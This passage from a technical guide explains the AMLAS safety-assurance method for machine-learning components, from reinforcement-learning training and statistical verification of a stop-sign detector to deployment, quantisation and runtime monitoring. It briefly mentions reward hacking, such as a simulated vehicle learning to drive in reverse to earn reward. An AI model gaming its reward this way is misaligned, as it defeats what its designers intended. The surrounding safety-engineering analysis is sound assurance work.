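The four data properties from Stage 3 still apply, but mainly to the simulator in which the agent practises. The simulator must reproduce real movement accurately, cover the operating environment and give the agent inputs like those it will receive in service. Balance means making the agent explore enough different situations and return to them when necessary.

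Leaving Stage 1 unchanged may be a missed opportunity, since hazards can arise from how an agent learns. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts an existing hazard analysis method to reinforcement learning and applies it to a drone that navigates and lands by itself. Engineers divide the task into subtasks, look for unsafe actions and the scenarios in which they cause losses, and change the training to prevent them. They then repeat the analysis on the new agent. A team could use this method for the hazard analysis that AMLAS-RL starts from.

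Imrie and colleagues demonstrate their method on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. The vehicle receives 48 range-sensor readings and controls the speed of its two wheels. Its surroundings contain an obstacle and eight unsafe zones that could damage the goods. It must reach the goal in at least 60% of missions, spend at most 20 time steps per mission in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

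The agent earns a reward for getting closer to the goal, and the developers intended it to lose 0.1 for being in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. But the published formula subtracts penalties that are already negative, so the agent would gain reward by crashing. The formulas for two of the verification checks also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. These are probably mistakes in the write-up, because the reported results make sense, but they are a reason to compare the reward function in the log with the one in the software.

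The team ran internal tests, general verification tests and a set of targeted tests in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. It also used the results of 5,000 trials to build a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour and calculated the same quantities from that:

| Test | Reached the goal | Average time steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, 1,000 trials | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
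| General verification, 500 trials | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Targeted verification, 250 trials | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Mathematical model | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the general results comply with the requirements, but two of the three requirements need stronger evidence. The success rate passes by a fraction of a percentage point, and a vehicle with a true success rate of 59% would score 60% or more in about a quarter of tests with 1,000 trials. The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones applies to each mission, so an average cannot show that every mission met it. If half the missions spent no time in the zones and the other half spent 32 steps there, the average would be 16 even though half the missions broke the limit. The team should report the share of missions that exceeded it.

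The targeted tests were the most informative. The vehicle missed its targets for reaching the goal and avoiding unsafe zones when it started near the obstacle. With only 250 trials, the shortfall in reaching the goal could be due to chance, but the vehicle averaged more than 23 steps in the unsafe zones, so some missions must have broken the limit. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to Stage 3 to reconsider the three plans.

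The example stops there, without retraining the vehicle. It describes Stage 6 but does not carry it out. Stage 6 would involve checking for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers did not want. For instance, the vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could endanger the goods. It also remains unresolved which stage the reward function belongs in. Developers write it in Stage 4, but it affects which situations the agent explores, which the Stage 3 training plan is supposed to govern.

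The whole example takes place in a simulator, so it cannot show whether a policy learned in simulation stays safe on a real machine. Imrie and colleagues plan to test this with a physical robot. The AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis, is another reinforcement-learning case, but it does not control a moving machine.

York researchers have also begun work on a robot arm for handling radioactive material inside sealed gloveboxes. *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) describes a laboratory version with an industrial arm, two 3D cameras and 3D-printed fuel pellets, and a simulated copy for training. The safety case would need evidence that the simulator's physics are accurate and that the copy resembles the real workspace. By June 2025, the team had applied AMLAS to the arm's training and deployment, and planned to apply it more comprehensively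 in the following months.

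## Stage 5: verifying the trained model

In Stage 5, a verification team checks the model on inputs that were not used to develop it. The team runs the checks in Activity 13 and records the results as artefact [Z]. In Activity 14, it fits the results into the verification pattern.

AMLAS requires at least one verification activity for every ML safety requirement. The team can use testing, formal verification (a mathematical proof that the model has a precisely stated property) or both, and must justify its choice. For the stop-sign detector, it will almost certainly need testing, because MLR1 sets a minimum average precision. Average precision is a score over a whole set of labelled pictures, so proofs about individual pictures would not show that the model meets the requirement.

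### The verification argument

The pattern has nine claims, and the team completes it once for each ML safety requirement:

| Claim | What the team asserts | Support |
|---|---|---|
| G5.1 | The model satisfies the ML safety requirement | G5.2, with G5.3, G5.4 or both |
| G5.2 | Verification was independent of development | Artefact [AA] |
| G5.3 | The model satisfies the requirement on the test data | G5.5, G5.6 and G5.9 |
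| G5.4 | Formal verification demonstrates the specified properties | G5.7 and G5.8 |
| G5.5 | The test results show that the model meets the requirement | Results [Z] |
| G5.6 | The test platform sufficiently represents the operational platform | Left to the team |
| G5.7 | The formal results prove that the properties hold in the model | Results [Z] |
| G5.8 | The formal model sufficiently represents the ML model and its environment | Left to the team |
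| G5.9 | The test data are sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement in the operating context | Artefact [AA] |

G5.3 concerns only the test data, but G5.1 is not limited to it. A reviewer can accept the step from G5.3 to G5.1 only if G5.9 is true, so G5.9 deserves the closest scrutiny. G5.9 also refers to the intent of the requirement, which gives the verification team grounds to look beyond the wording. For example, MLR1 is meant to make the car stop at junctions, so a test set of large, nearby signs would not be sufficient.

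For G5.2, Hawkins and colleagues want verification to be more independent of development the more critical the model is. Separate data may be enough for a less critical model, while a more critical one may need separate engineers or even a separate organisation. In the 2021 guidance, artefact [AA] is a log that includes how the team kept the verification data from the developers. The 2025 paper's diagrams rename it a justification of the verification data. A team using the newer version should still record who had access to the data, because justifying the choice of data does not show that verification was independent.

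The guidance leaves G5.6 and G5.8 undeveloped. To support G5.6, the team might show that its workstation resizes and compresses camera frames exactly as the car's computer does. Engineers repeat the tests on the target hardware in Stage 6, which should expose differences that the team missed.

### Hidden data and hard cases

If the developers could see the verification data and found that the model missed a sign behind a holly bush, they might fix the error by training on that picture. The next model might be no better at detecting other signs behind foliage.

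The verification team also looks for scenes that combine difficult conditions, because these are rare in ordinary footage. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a vehicle approaching on the wrong side of a foggy, rainy and icy road. The car could encounter this scene, but a data set that reflects normal driving would probably not include it. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues add pictures at the extremes of the robustness table and combinations that have troubled human drivers or earlier autonomous systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. If the team cannot obtain real pictures of these combinations, it alters existing ones.

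When a model fails a test, the team may need to run more tests on similar inputs. In one of the 2021 examples, a network that predicts stopping distances is safe at every tested combination of temperature, humidity and rainfall except three. The team then gathers more data around those three points to find out how far the unsafe regions extend.

The two versions of AMLAS differ on coverage. The 2021 guidance requires evidence that clearly covers the features in the robustness requirement and their combinations. The 2025 paper does not require verification data to be complete, because complete coverage is unlikely for most real systems. A team could satisfy both by listing which of the stop-sign detector's 1,728 combinations it tested and arguing separately about the rest.

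### Why the test rate is not the road rate

A test set full of hard cases is good for finding failures but poor for estimating how often they happen. SR2, the allocated requirement that limits false stop signs to below 1% of frames, illustrates the problem. Suppose that 2% of frames on the road are foggy, but the verification team makes half of its frames foggy. The figures for these two detectors are invented:

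| Detector | False signs in fog | False signs in clear air | Rate on the verification data | Rate on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.26% |
| B | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.65% | 1.18% |

Detector A exceeds the limit on the verification data and meets it on the road, while B does the opposite. B's result is plausible because a camera in thick fog picks up few objects that a detector could mistake for a stop sign. A team therefore cannot assume that a hard test set gives a cautious estimate, since conditions that increase one kind of error may reduce another.

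If the team knows how common each condition is, it can weight the results accordingly:

*p*(road) = Σ *w*(*c*) × *p*(*c*),

where *w*(*c*) is the share of driving that takes place in condition *c* and *p*(*c*) is the error rate in that condition. This works only if the frames from each condition are a fair sample of it, and frames that a tester picked because they looked troublesome are not.

A better solution is to hide two data sets from the developers, one of hard cases for finding failures and one randomly sampled from ordinary driving for estimating rates. AMLAS does not require the random sample, but without representative data the team has no direct evidence for a probability such as SR2.

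### How many frames are enough?

Suppose the team has a random sample of independent frames without stop signs. A detector with a false-sign rate of 1% has a 4.95% chance of reporting no signs in 299 frames (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495), and 299 is the smallest sample for which this chance is below 5%. A detector that makes no false report in 299 frames therefore supports the claim "below 1%" at 95% confidence. This means that a detector with a rate of 1% or more would pass the test less than 5% of the time, not that this detector has a 95% chance of meeting SR2.

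Each false sign the team sees increases the number of frames it needs, to 473 for one, 628 for two and 1,049 for five. The team should fix the size of the test and the number of permitted errors in advance, because adding frames until the result looks good gives it extra chances to pass by luck.

A short test also rejects many good detectors. A detector with a true error rate of 0.5% easily meets SR2, yet it has only a 22% chance of passing a 299-frame test that permits no errors. If the team uses 1,049 frames and permits five errors, its chance of passing rises to about 57%.

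Real video needs far more material, because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. Suppose the team tests on six-second clips of 180 frames, each from a different place, and no clip contains more than one false sign. The number of clips it needs depends on how long a false sign lasts:

| Duration of a false sign | Share of clips affected at a rate of 1% | Error-free clips needed | Frames |
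|---|---|---|---|
| 18 frames | 10% | 29 | 5,220 |
| The whole clip | 1% | 299 | 53,820 |

The second row could describe advertising boards that the detector mistakes for stop signs the whole time they are in view. Filming one board 299 times would not help, because the detector would probably treat it the same way each time. Missed signs pose the same problem, since 180 frames of one stop sign may count as little more than a single observation.

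To get the same assurance in every combination of the robustness table, the team would need 299 independent frames for each of the 1,728 combinations, or 516,672 in total. Even a detector with a false-sign rate of 0.1% in every combination would, by chance, fail the error-free test in about a quarter of them.

Neither the 2021 guidance nor the 2025 paper sets a confidence level or a minimum test size. A single figure for all industries would make little sense, because the consequences of an error vary so much. But AMLAS could require each team to state and justify its confidence level.

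As in Stage 4, repeated attempts weaken the evidence. If five successive models each have a false-sign rate of exactly 1%, the chance that at least one passes a test on 299 fresh frames is about 22%. The safety case should therefore disclose how many models failed verification before one passed.

The developers also need to know why a model failed, which is hard to explain while keeping the verification data secret from them. Hawkins and colleagues suggest using counterexamples from formal verification to guide further development, but a counterexample may be a slightly altered verification picture, so sharing it could reveal the data. The verification team could instead describe the kind of failure, such as errors on half-hidden signs in fog, and replace any picture it has to reveal.

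### Local robustness

A test examines one input at a time, whereas a proof can cover infinitely many. Formal verification has proved useful for local robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not alter the output. A model *h* is locally robust at an input *x*, up to a distance *ε*, if

*h*(*x*′) = *h*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ ≤ *ε*.

The expression ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ is the largest change to any single value in the picture. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and *ε* is 0.01, every value may rise or fall by up to 0.01, independently of the others. A 32 × 32 colour picture has 3,072 values. Even if each value could only rise by *ε*, fall by *ε* or stay the same, there would be 3³⁰⁷² pictures to test.

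Many verifiers work with ranges instead. Suppose part of a network calculates 2*a* − *b*, where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier calculates such ranges layer by layer until it reaches the output. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is higher than the highest possible score for any other class, no permitted change can alter the answer.

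The calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones, because simple range arithmetic ignores how the values are related. If *a* lies between 0 and 1, then *a* − *a* is always 0, but subtracting the range from itself gives −1 to 1. A verifier may therefore fail to prove a true property. It can split the problem into smaller cases and calculate tighter ranges for each, continuing until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

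A model can be locally robust and still wrong, for example if it mistakes a stop sign for an advertisement and keeps doing so under every small change to the pixels. A proof of local robustness also covers only one picture and small variations of it, so the team needs a separate proof for each picture.

### From pixel distances to fog

Hawkins and colleagues point out that users learn little about how a network will perform in rain from a guarantee that covers only pixel changes of less than 0.06. The same is true of fog, which might raise a dark pixel in an image of a sign from 0.2 to 0.6, a change of 0.4. Proving robustness to every change of up to 0.4 would be unrealistic, because those changes include patterns of noise that would make the sign unreadable to anyone.

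Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, describe a tool that measures robustness by the level of haze. It blends each pixel *x* with a fog colour *C*:

*x*′ = (1 − *ε*)*x* + *εC*.

Here *ε* is the haze level, from 0 (a clear picture) to 1 (solid fog). All the pixels change together, so the verifier only has to check the pictures between those two extremes.

DeepCert can use either tests or proofs. In test mode, it searches for the haze level at which the model starts to misread the sign, halving the range of possible levels at each step. Nine halvings narrow the range to less than 0.002. But this tries only a few levels, so the model might fail at a lower, untested level. In formal mode, a verifier called Marabou checks every level up to a limit.

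One DeepCert experiment used pictures of German speed-limit signs. For one picture, two small networks withstood the same pixel change, 0.002, but one kept giving the right answer up to a haze level of 0.451, while the other failed at 0.225. For another picture, the network that tolerated less pixel change withstood more haze. Choosing a model by its pixel robustness could therefore select the one that does worse in haze.

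The formal results covered these two networks, which were about 82% and 85% accurate, and 30 pictures from one class of sign. Proofs and tests gave the same haze limits for all 30. The researchers tested their convolutional networks, which were over 98% accurate, but did not formally verify them. Even if the 30 pictures had been a random sample, complete agreement would show only, with 95% confidence, that proofs and tests differ on fewer than about 10% of similar pictures.

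The convolutional networks assigned a blank, fog-coloured picture to one class of speed sign, so they seemed almost unaffected by haze for that class. In fog, a stop-sign detector with the same bias would miss few signs but report many that aren't there, so the team also needs to run the fog test on pictures without stop signs.

### What the fog plot can support

Paterson and colleagues propose using DeepCert on the stop-sign detector. Their plot shows that average precision falls as haze increases, and that the detector violates MLR1 at haze levels above 0.5. They suggest that if haze stays below that level in normal operation, the team may argue that the detector meets its robustness requirements. The plot is illustrative and does not show measurements of a real detector.

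A real plot of this kind would come from tests. DeepCert formally guarantees that haze below a given level will not cause a misclassification in any of the pictures checked. This guarantee applies to classifiers, which give each picture one label, whereas a detector also has to locate the sign. Paterson and colleagues would use a separate method to verify the bounding boxes against small input changes. Neither guarantee directly proves that average precision stays above 0.90 on new pictures.

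The stated objective is for the detector to be at least as capable in fog as a highly competent human driver. The plot contains no results for human drivers, so the team would also have to measure how well drivers find the signs in the same pictures.

The team must also relate *ε* to real fog. Paterson, Wu and colleagues describe it as a proxy for the density of the haze. An engineer can convert it to visibility by assuming uniform fog in daylight and pixel values proportional to brightness. Meteorologists commonly define visibility, *V*, as the distance over which the air lets through 5% of a beam of light. For a sign at distance *d*, this gives

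*ε* = 1 − 0.05^(*d*/*V*).

| Visibility | Haze level for a sign 80 metres away | Distance at which the haze level reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 metres | 0.21 | 231 metres |
| 350 metres | 0.50 | 81 metres |
| 200 metres | 0.70 | 46 metres |
| 100 metres | 0.91 | 23 metres |

A sign 80 metres away reaches a limit of 0.5 when visibility falls to about 350 metres. If visibility fell to 100 metres, the team would have evidence only for signs within 23 metres, although SR1 requires detection from 80 metres. The car would have to slow down, or the operating environment description would have to exclude such fog.

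DeepCert's formula also applies the same haze to the whole picture, but real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones. The team should check the predicted limit against photographs taken in fog of known visibility.

### How far verifiers scale

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ranked 13. Both reports call neural network verification an open problem. The following tasks appeared in both years:

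| Task | Size | Property to check |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 parameters; five inputs | Ten properties of the network's advice on turning |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million parameters; pictures up to 64 pixels square | The label stays the same when pixels change |
| Object detection | A cut-down YOLO; pictures 52 pixels square | At least one box still identifies the same object |
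| Photograph classification | 138 million parameters; about 150,000 input values | The label stays the same when one or more pixels change |

These are the sizes of the networks that researchers try to verify, and a tool may fail on many of the problems in a task. The collision-avoidance networks are small, and their inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so an engineer can specify input ranges that have a physical meaning. Networks that take camera pictures are larger, and ranges of pixel values don't have that kind of meaning.

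The object-detection task is the closest to the stop-sign detector, but it uses a version of YOLO with a much smaller network in place of the main part. Its images contain about 8,000 values each, compared with over six million in a high-definition frame. The property also does not limit additional false boxes, so proving it would not support SR2.

Networks trained to make proofs easier can still be too hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues report results for six such networks, using α,β-CROWN, the tool that won in both years. One network classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, the tool proved that the answer was right and would stay right if every pixel value changed by up to 2/255. A wider network classified more photographs correctly (85.4%), but the tool could prove this for fewer of them (60.3%).

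It is unclear which of the two networks is more robust, because the tool ran out of time on 6.6% of the pictures for the first and 14.3% for the second. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks were unfinished after 1,000 seconds each, and these took about 35 days of computing in total.

A safety case also has to justify trust in the verifier. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and it includes some problems with known answers so that the organisers can detect faulty tools. A team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, for two months to produce most of Vibecheck, which came second in 2026. Some tools also give answers without proving them, and a team that cites such an answer under G5.7 should not call it a proof. SobolBox may report that a property holds because its search found no violation, and one of the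 methods in NNV gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

Rounding affects G5.8. The competition's earlier rules allowed small numerical violations, so judges could in principle accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to fit the problem exactly, but a tool still earns full points if the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001. Such a near miss does not count against another tool's proof, so judges can still credit both. Some borderline results also depend on the software that runs the network. The team therefore has to show that its proof allows for rounding in the car's own software.

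## Stage 6: deployment and monitoring in operation

In Stage 5, engineers test the trained model on stored pictures, often on a developer's workstation. In Stage 6, they install it in the car and have to show that the installed component meets the allocated requirements SR1, SR2 and SR3, and will continue to meet them in service.

### Two versions of the stage

The 2021 guidance assumes the model will make mistakes. In Activity 15, engineers connect the model to its sensors and to the software that uses its results. They also predict what errors it will make and record them in an erroneous behaviour log, [DD]. The log includes faulty inputs, such as camera noise or deliberate tampering. The surrounding system must stay acceptably safe despite these errors.

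In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a pedestrian briefly disappears behind another object. Because a person can't simply vanish, the system ignores gaps in detection of a few frames once it has detected someone. In the stop-sign car, the same rule would keep a real sign in the object database while a lorry blocked the view, but it would also keep a false sign there for longer. The log should record both effects.

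In Activity 16, engineers test the system in operational scenarios ([EE]), such as negotiating a roundabout. They can use a simulator, real hardware connected to a simulated world, or a shadow deployment, in which the new component runs in the real setting while an established system stays in control. In Activity 17, they complete an argument with nine claims. Three of them concern error tolerance: the system's design accounts for the predicted errors (G6.6), the system monitors for them sufficiently (G6.8), and its response to them is acceptable (G6.9).

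In the 2025 paper, engineers instead start by listing what they assumed about the processor, sensors, software libraries and inputs, then check the real platform against the list. They write a test plan that gives the expected outcomes and justifies the choice of tests, run the tests, and complete an argument with six claims.

| | 2021 guidance | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Activities in AMLAS | 17 | 18 |
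| Artefacts in AMLAS | [A] to [HH] | [A] to [JJ] |
| Claims in the deployment pattern | 9 | 6 |
| [DD] | Erroneous behaviour log | Deployment assumptions log |
| [EE] | Operational scenarios | Deployment platform specification |
| [FF] | Integration test results | Deployment validation report |
| [GG] | Blank deployment pattern | Integration test plan |
| [HH] | Completed deployment argument | Integration test results |
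| [II] | Not used | Blank deployment pattern |
| [JJ] | Not used | Completed deployment argument |

The newer version of AMLAS better handles the component's move from workstation to car. The 2021 guidance also required engineers to check the hardware, but it did not call for a separate document or claim covering that check. A written test plan also helps, because a team that states the results it expects in advance will find it harder to excuse a poor result.

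The pattern is now less explicit about the tolerance of errors. The new claim, G6.4, is that a through-life process will ensure that any violations of the deployment assumptions "are acceptably managed". But a detector can make dangerous errors while every assumption holds. SR1 permits misses in 5% of frames, even in good weather and on the right hardware. Paterson and colleagues say that the wider system must be able to recover when the component fails to meet its requirements, but their pattern contains no claim that it can.

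G6.4 also has no evidence beneath it in the published pattern, only the assumptions log as context. Before release, a team can support a claim about the future only with a plan and with tests of the monitors and fallbacks. The 2025 version no longer includes the operational scenarios as a named artefact, and it drops the claim that any simulator represents the real system. A team using this version would do well to keep the old log and put G6.6, G6.8 and G6.9 back into the argument.

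### Moving the stop-sign detector to the car

In the stop-sign example, the car has the computer the engineers specified, but that computer needs TensorFlow Lite, a lighter library than TensorFlow, which the developers used to train the model. TensorFlow Lite requires them to quantise the model's weights, which means storing them at lower precision.

A common method replaces each 32-bit weight *w* with a whole number *q* between −127 and 127, which takes a quarter of the memory. A group of weights shares one scale, *s*:

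*w* ≈ *s* × *q*, where *s* is the size of the largest weight in the group divided by 127.

If the largest weight is 1.27, *s* is 0.01 and a weight of 0.123 becomes 0.12. If the group also contains one unusually large weight of 12.7, *s* rises to 0.1, so 0.123 becomes 0.1 and every weight smaller than 0.05 becomes zero. Millions of such changes can alter the detector's confidence scores, and sometimes its boxes.

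Paterson and colleagues therefore require the team to rerun the verification activities on the car's hardware and show that the degraded model still satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3. The team has to measure missed signs, false reports and position errors at the confidence threshold the car uses. Suppose the car accepts a sign when the confidence score is at least 0.60, and quantisation lowers every score by 0.03. The ranking of the detections stays the same, so average precision doesn't change and the model still passes MLR1, but the car now ignores every sign that used to score between 0.60 and 0.63.

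It should also compare the two models frame by frame. In an invented test of 10,000 frames that each contain a sign, both models miss the sign in 400 frames, only the original misses it in 20, and only the quantised model misses it in 90. Recall falls from 95.8% to 95.1%, which still satisfies SR1 if the requirement applies to the pooled frames. But the 90 new misses might all come from one distant sign that the car no longer detects in time. Any proof about the original network also needs repeating for the quantised network, which is a different function.

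Timing can also change. Hawkins and colleagues mention the longest time the component takes to produce a result and delays in fetching its inputs. At 60 miles an hour, an extra 200 milliseconds of delay uses up more than 5 of the 80 metres that SR1 allows.

### What a monitor can detect without the right answer

Paterson and colleagues divide monitoring into online and offline. Online monitoring checks the component while it is running, so that the system can switch to another component or a safer mode. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector approved only for daylight. The car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

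The fallback has to work in the time available. At 30 miles an hour, a car reaches a stop sign 80 metres away in about six seconds, so a driver who needed eight seconds to take over would be too late to stop.

Light is easy to measure. However, the 2025 paper describes online monitoring as continuous evaluation of the component's performance against its safety requirements, which is much harder. To calculate the share of stop signs that the detector misses, the car would need to know where all the signs are, and if it knew that, it would not need the detector. In practice, monitors look for indirect signs of trouble:

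| What the monitor checks | Example | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | It is too dark for the camera | Errors in permitted light |
| Inputs | A frame looks unlike the training pictures | Errors on familiar-looking frames |
| Confidence | A box has a low score | A missed sign, which has no box |
| Agreement with other sources | The map records a sign that the detector has not found | A sign that is also missing from the map |
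| Consistency over time | A sign first appears 35 metres away | A sign that the detector never finds |

The last check identifies missed signs only after the fact. If the detector first reports a fixed sign at 35 metres and nothing was blocking the view, it probably missed the sign between 80 and 35 metres. This result comes too late to help at this junction, but it is useful evidence for the safety case.

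*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to explain why inputs can be unfamiliar for different reasons. A Chinese sign is outside the operating environment of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may have had too few pictures to learn from. The model may also fail to recognise a sign that the data did cover because of the training settings the developers chose. A monitor that checks only whether the car is within its stated operating conditions would miss the last two problems.

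Most monitors for unfamiliar inputs use the model's own confidence or its internal representation of the picture. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither shows whether an input comes from outside the training distribution, because a classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, it represented dogs much like cats. A standard monitor separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A stop-sign detector may likewise represent a red advertising board as an ordinary stop sign, with high confidence.

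A monitor can instead learn to predict misses. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) compared the internal features of a YOLO detector with those of a general-purpose vision model. They trained their monitor on labelled pictures, so it needs no labels in operation. The detector found 64.3% of the people in a set of test photographs, and 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted.

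This is an improvement, but the detector still missed more than 15% of the people in the accepted pictures. The advantage over other monitors also shrank in unfamiliar conditions. In rain, snow and fog, the detector found 71.4% of the people in the accepted pictures, compared with 68.3% with a simpler monitor. The researchers set the alarm to reject about 5% of the pictures in which the detector had found everyone. At 30 frames a second, that could mean up to 5,400 false alarms an hour, so a car would have to wait for several alarms in a row before slowing down, and would react later to real failures.

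### Counting successes and failures in service

Engineers can also use operational data to revise their confidence in the safety case. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) does this for an automated parking system, using argument patterns like those in AMLAS and linking confidence values to operational evidence.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, work through the arithmetic for a detector of traffic cones, which had a recall of 95.66% in testing. Their monitor looks at ten frames at a time. A frame counts as a failure if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance, and as a success otherwise. With *r* successes and *s* failures,

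belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

Ten successes give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. The method merges these values into the confidence in the claim about the detector's performance. Successes raise that confidence gradually, while any failure brings an immediate extra penalty.

The penalty is sensible, but the method counts successes too generously. It would never record a failure for a detector that missed one cone in three in every frame, though that detector's recall would be only 67%. Frames without cones also count as successes. If a stop-sign car used the same rule on a road where 99% of frames contain no sign, nearly all the increase in confidence in its detector would come from frames with no sign to detect. The monitor also needs the true positions of the cones, which are available only because the experiment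 runs in a simulator.

A team could run the detector in shadow mode on real roads and label a sample of the recordings later. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) recommends keeping a separate count for each situation, such as a wet night with little wind, because one overall failure rate can hide a local weakness. For example, if the detector missed 50 of 9,900 stop signs in dry weather and ten of 100 in heavy rain, its overall miss rate would be 0.6%, but its miss rate in heavy rain would be 10%.

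The method also tracks uncertainty, which by the formula above is about 0.02 after 100 signs in rain and 0.4 after three signs in snow. When it is unclear which situation the car is in, the method divides each observation among the possible ones. The method suits the stop-sign detector much better than a single score does, but few of the 1,728 combinations in the detector's robustness table would collect enough observations to support a firm conclusion.

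### Autonomous taxiing

Paterson and colleagues' example of online monitoring is research at NASA's Ames Research Center on an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a conventional controller steers.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, address practical drift, in which operators gradually relax safety margins to improve performance. Because no accident follows, nobody notices that the risk has risen. They propose connecting measurements from operation to a diagram of how accidents could happen. The diagram shows initiating events (such as obscured runway markings), the barriers that should stop them, and the outcome to avoid (here, an aircraft running off the side of the runway).

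One barrier disengages the network when the aircraft strays too far from the centreline. In the illustrative figures, it worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated reliability was 24/32 = 0.75. The operator then lets the aircraft stray further before the barrier acts, so that it spends less time on the runway. The team keeps counting failures by the original rule and records four in ten taxi operations. The new estimate is

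(24 + 6)/(32 + 10) = 0.714.

The estimated chance of obscured markings also rises, from 5% to 6.7%. Together, these changes raise the probability of running off the runway from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, a ratio of 1.49. The ratio shows the increase, but the official risk category stays "low". When the operator also delays emergency braking, the probability reaches 24 in 100,000, which exceeds the safety target even if no aircraft has left the runway.

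Linking the data to the risk of an accident is a clear improvement on a monitor that only reports a broken claim, but the calculation is less sound. It counts the six operations without a failure as successes for the barrier, and also as operations in which the markings were not obscured. They cannot be both, because by the paper's own reasoning the barrier acts only when the markings are obscured. As with the cone detector, occasions that did not test the safeguard are counted as successes. If the barrier did not act in those six operations, its estimated reliability is 24/36, or 0.667.

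Ten operations are also too few. A barrier that still worked 75% of the time would fail four or more times in about 22% of samples of ten. Denney and Pai propose accepting at most two failures in ten, but an unchanged barrier would exceed that limit in 47% of samples. An operator who saw so many false alarms might start to ignore them.

Denney and Pai revise the risk between missions, so their method cannot stop an aircraft that is drifting off the runway now. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020), an earlier paper from the same group, tries to do this with a statistical model that estimates the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline. The model combines the network's recent outputs, the camera image, how the aircraft moves and a check for unusual images. When the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the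 claim of safe taxiing no longer holds, and the system can command the aircraft to slow down or stop.

The system has no access to the aircraft's true position in operation, but the researchers had it for the simulated runs they used to build the model. In simulated overcast conditions at 12:15 p.m., one network's own estimates revealed only 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was outside the limit. The statistical model detected 99% of them, but it also wrongly reported a violation in 20% of the safe cases, which would cause many needless stops. The researchers' data may have covered overcast weather that this network had not trained on, so part of the advantage could come from better data rather than the method. A monitor built from the same pictures as the detector might fail in the same cases.

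### When the requirements no longer fit

Offline monitoring looks for changes that make the requirements unsuitable. For example, after a prostate cancer system went into use, its developers found a hazard that their original analysis had missed, so they had to revise the analysis.

Practical drift can have the same effect on a car. With gentle braking, SR1's 80 metres are enough only up to about 49 miles an hour. If a fleet operator later allows speeds of 59 miles an hour, the car needs about 116 metres. The detector may still meet SR1, so a monitor that compares it with SR1 would raise no alarm. Someone has to compare the way people use the car with the assumptions behind the requirement, and the safety case should specify who does this and how often.

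### Updating the model

Both versions of AMLAS require engineers to repeat Stage 6 whenever they deploy an update. Neither gives a rule for deciding how much of the earlier work to repeat. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests a starting point: an update that preserves what the rest of the system relies on may need only local checks, while one that changes the boundary between components may undermine several later claims. For the stop-sign detector, this could mean:

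| Change | Work to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the software library | Platform checks, integration tests and any proofs that depend on the library |
| Retraining with more foggy pictures | Stages 3 to 6, including tests in clear weather, where the new model may do worse |
| New camera | Checks that the old pictures are still relevant, then verification and deployment |
| Higher top speed | All six stages, starting with the allocated requirements |

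The same paper notes that a shift in the inputs may make a monitor's threshold unreliable even if the system remains safe. A monitor that uses the detector's internal features, like that of Zimmermann and colleagues, may need retraining whenever the detector changes.

Hodge and colleagues describe an update strategy that sets out in advance how the system responds to a monitor's alert, how engineers assess the alert's importance and how they fix the cause. The review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes arrangements in which monitoring triggers new evidence and a fresh safety evaluation. It also mentions SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that combines a safety case with a run-time guard against unfamiliar inputs.

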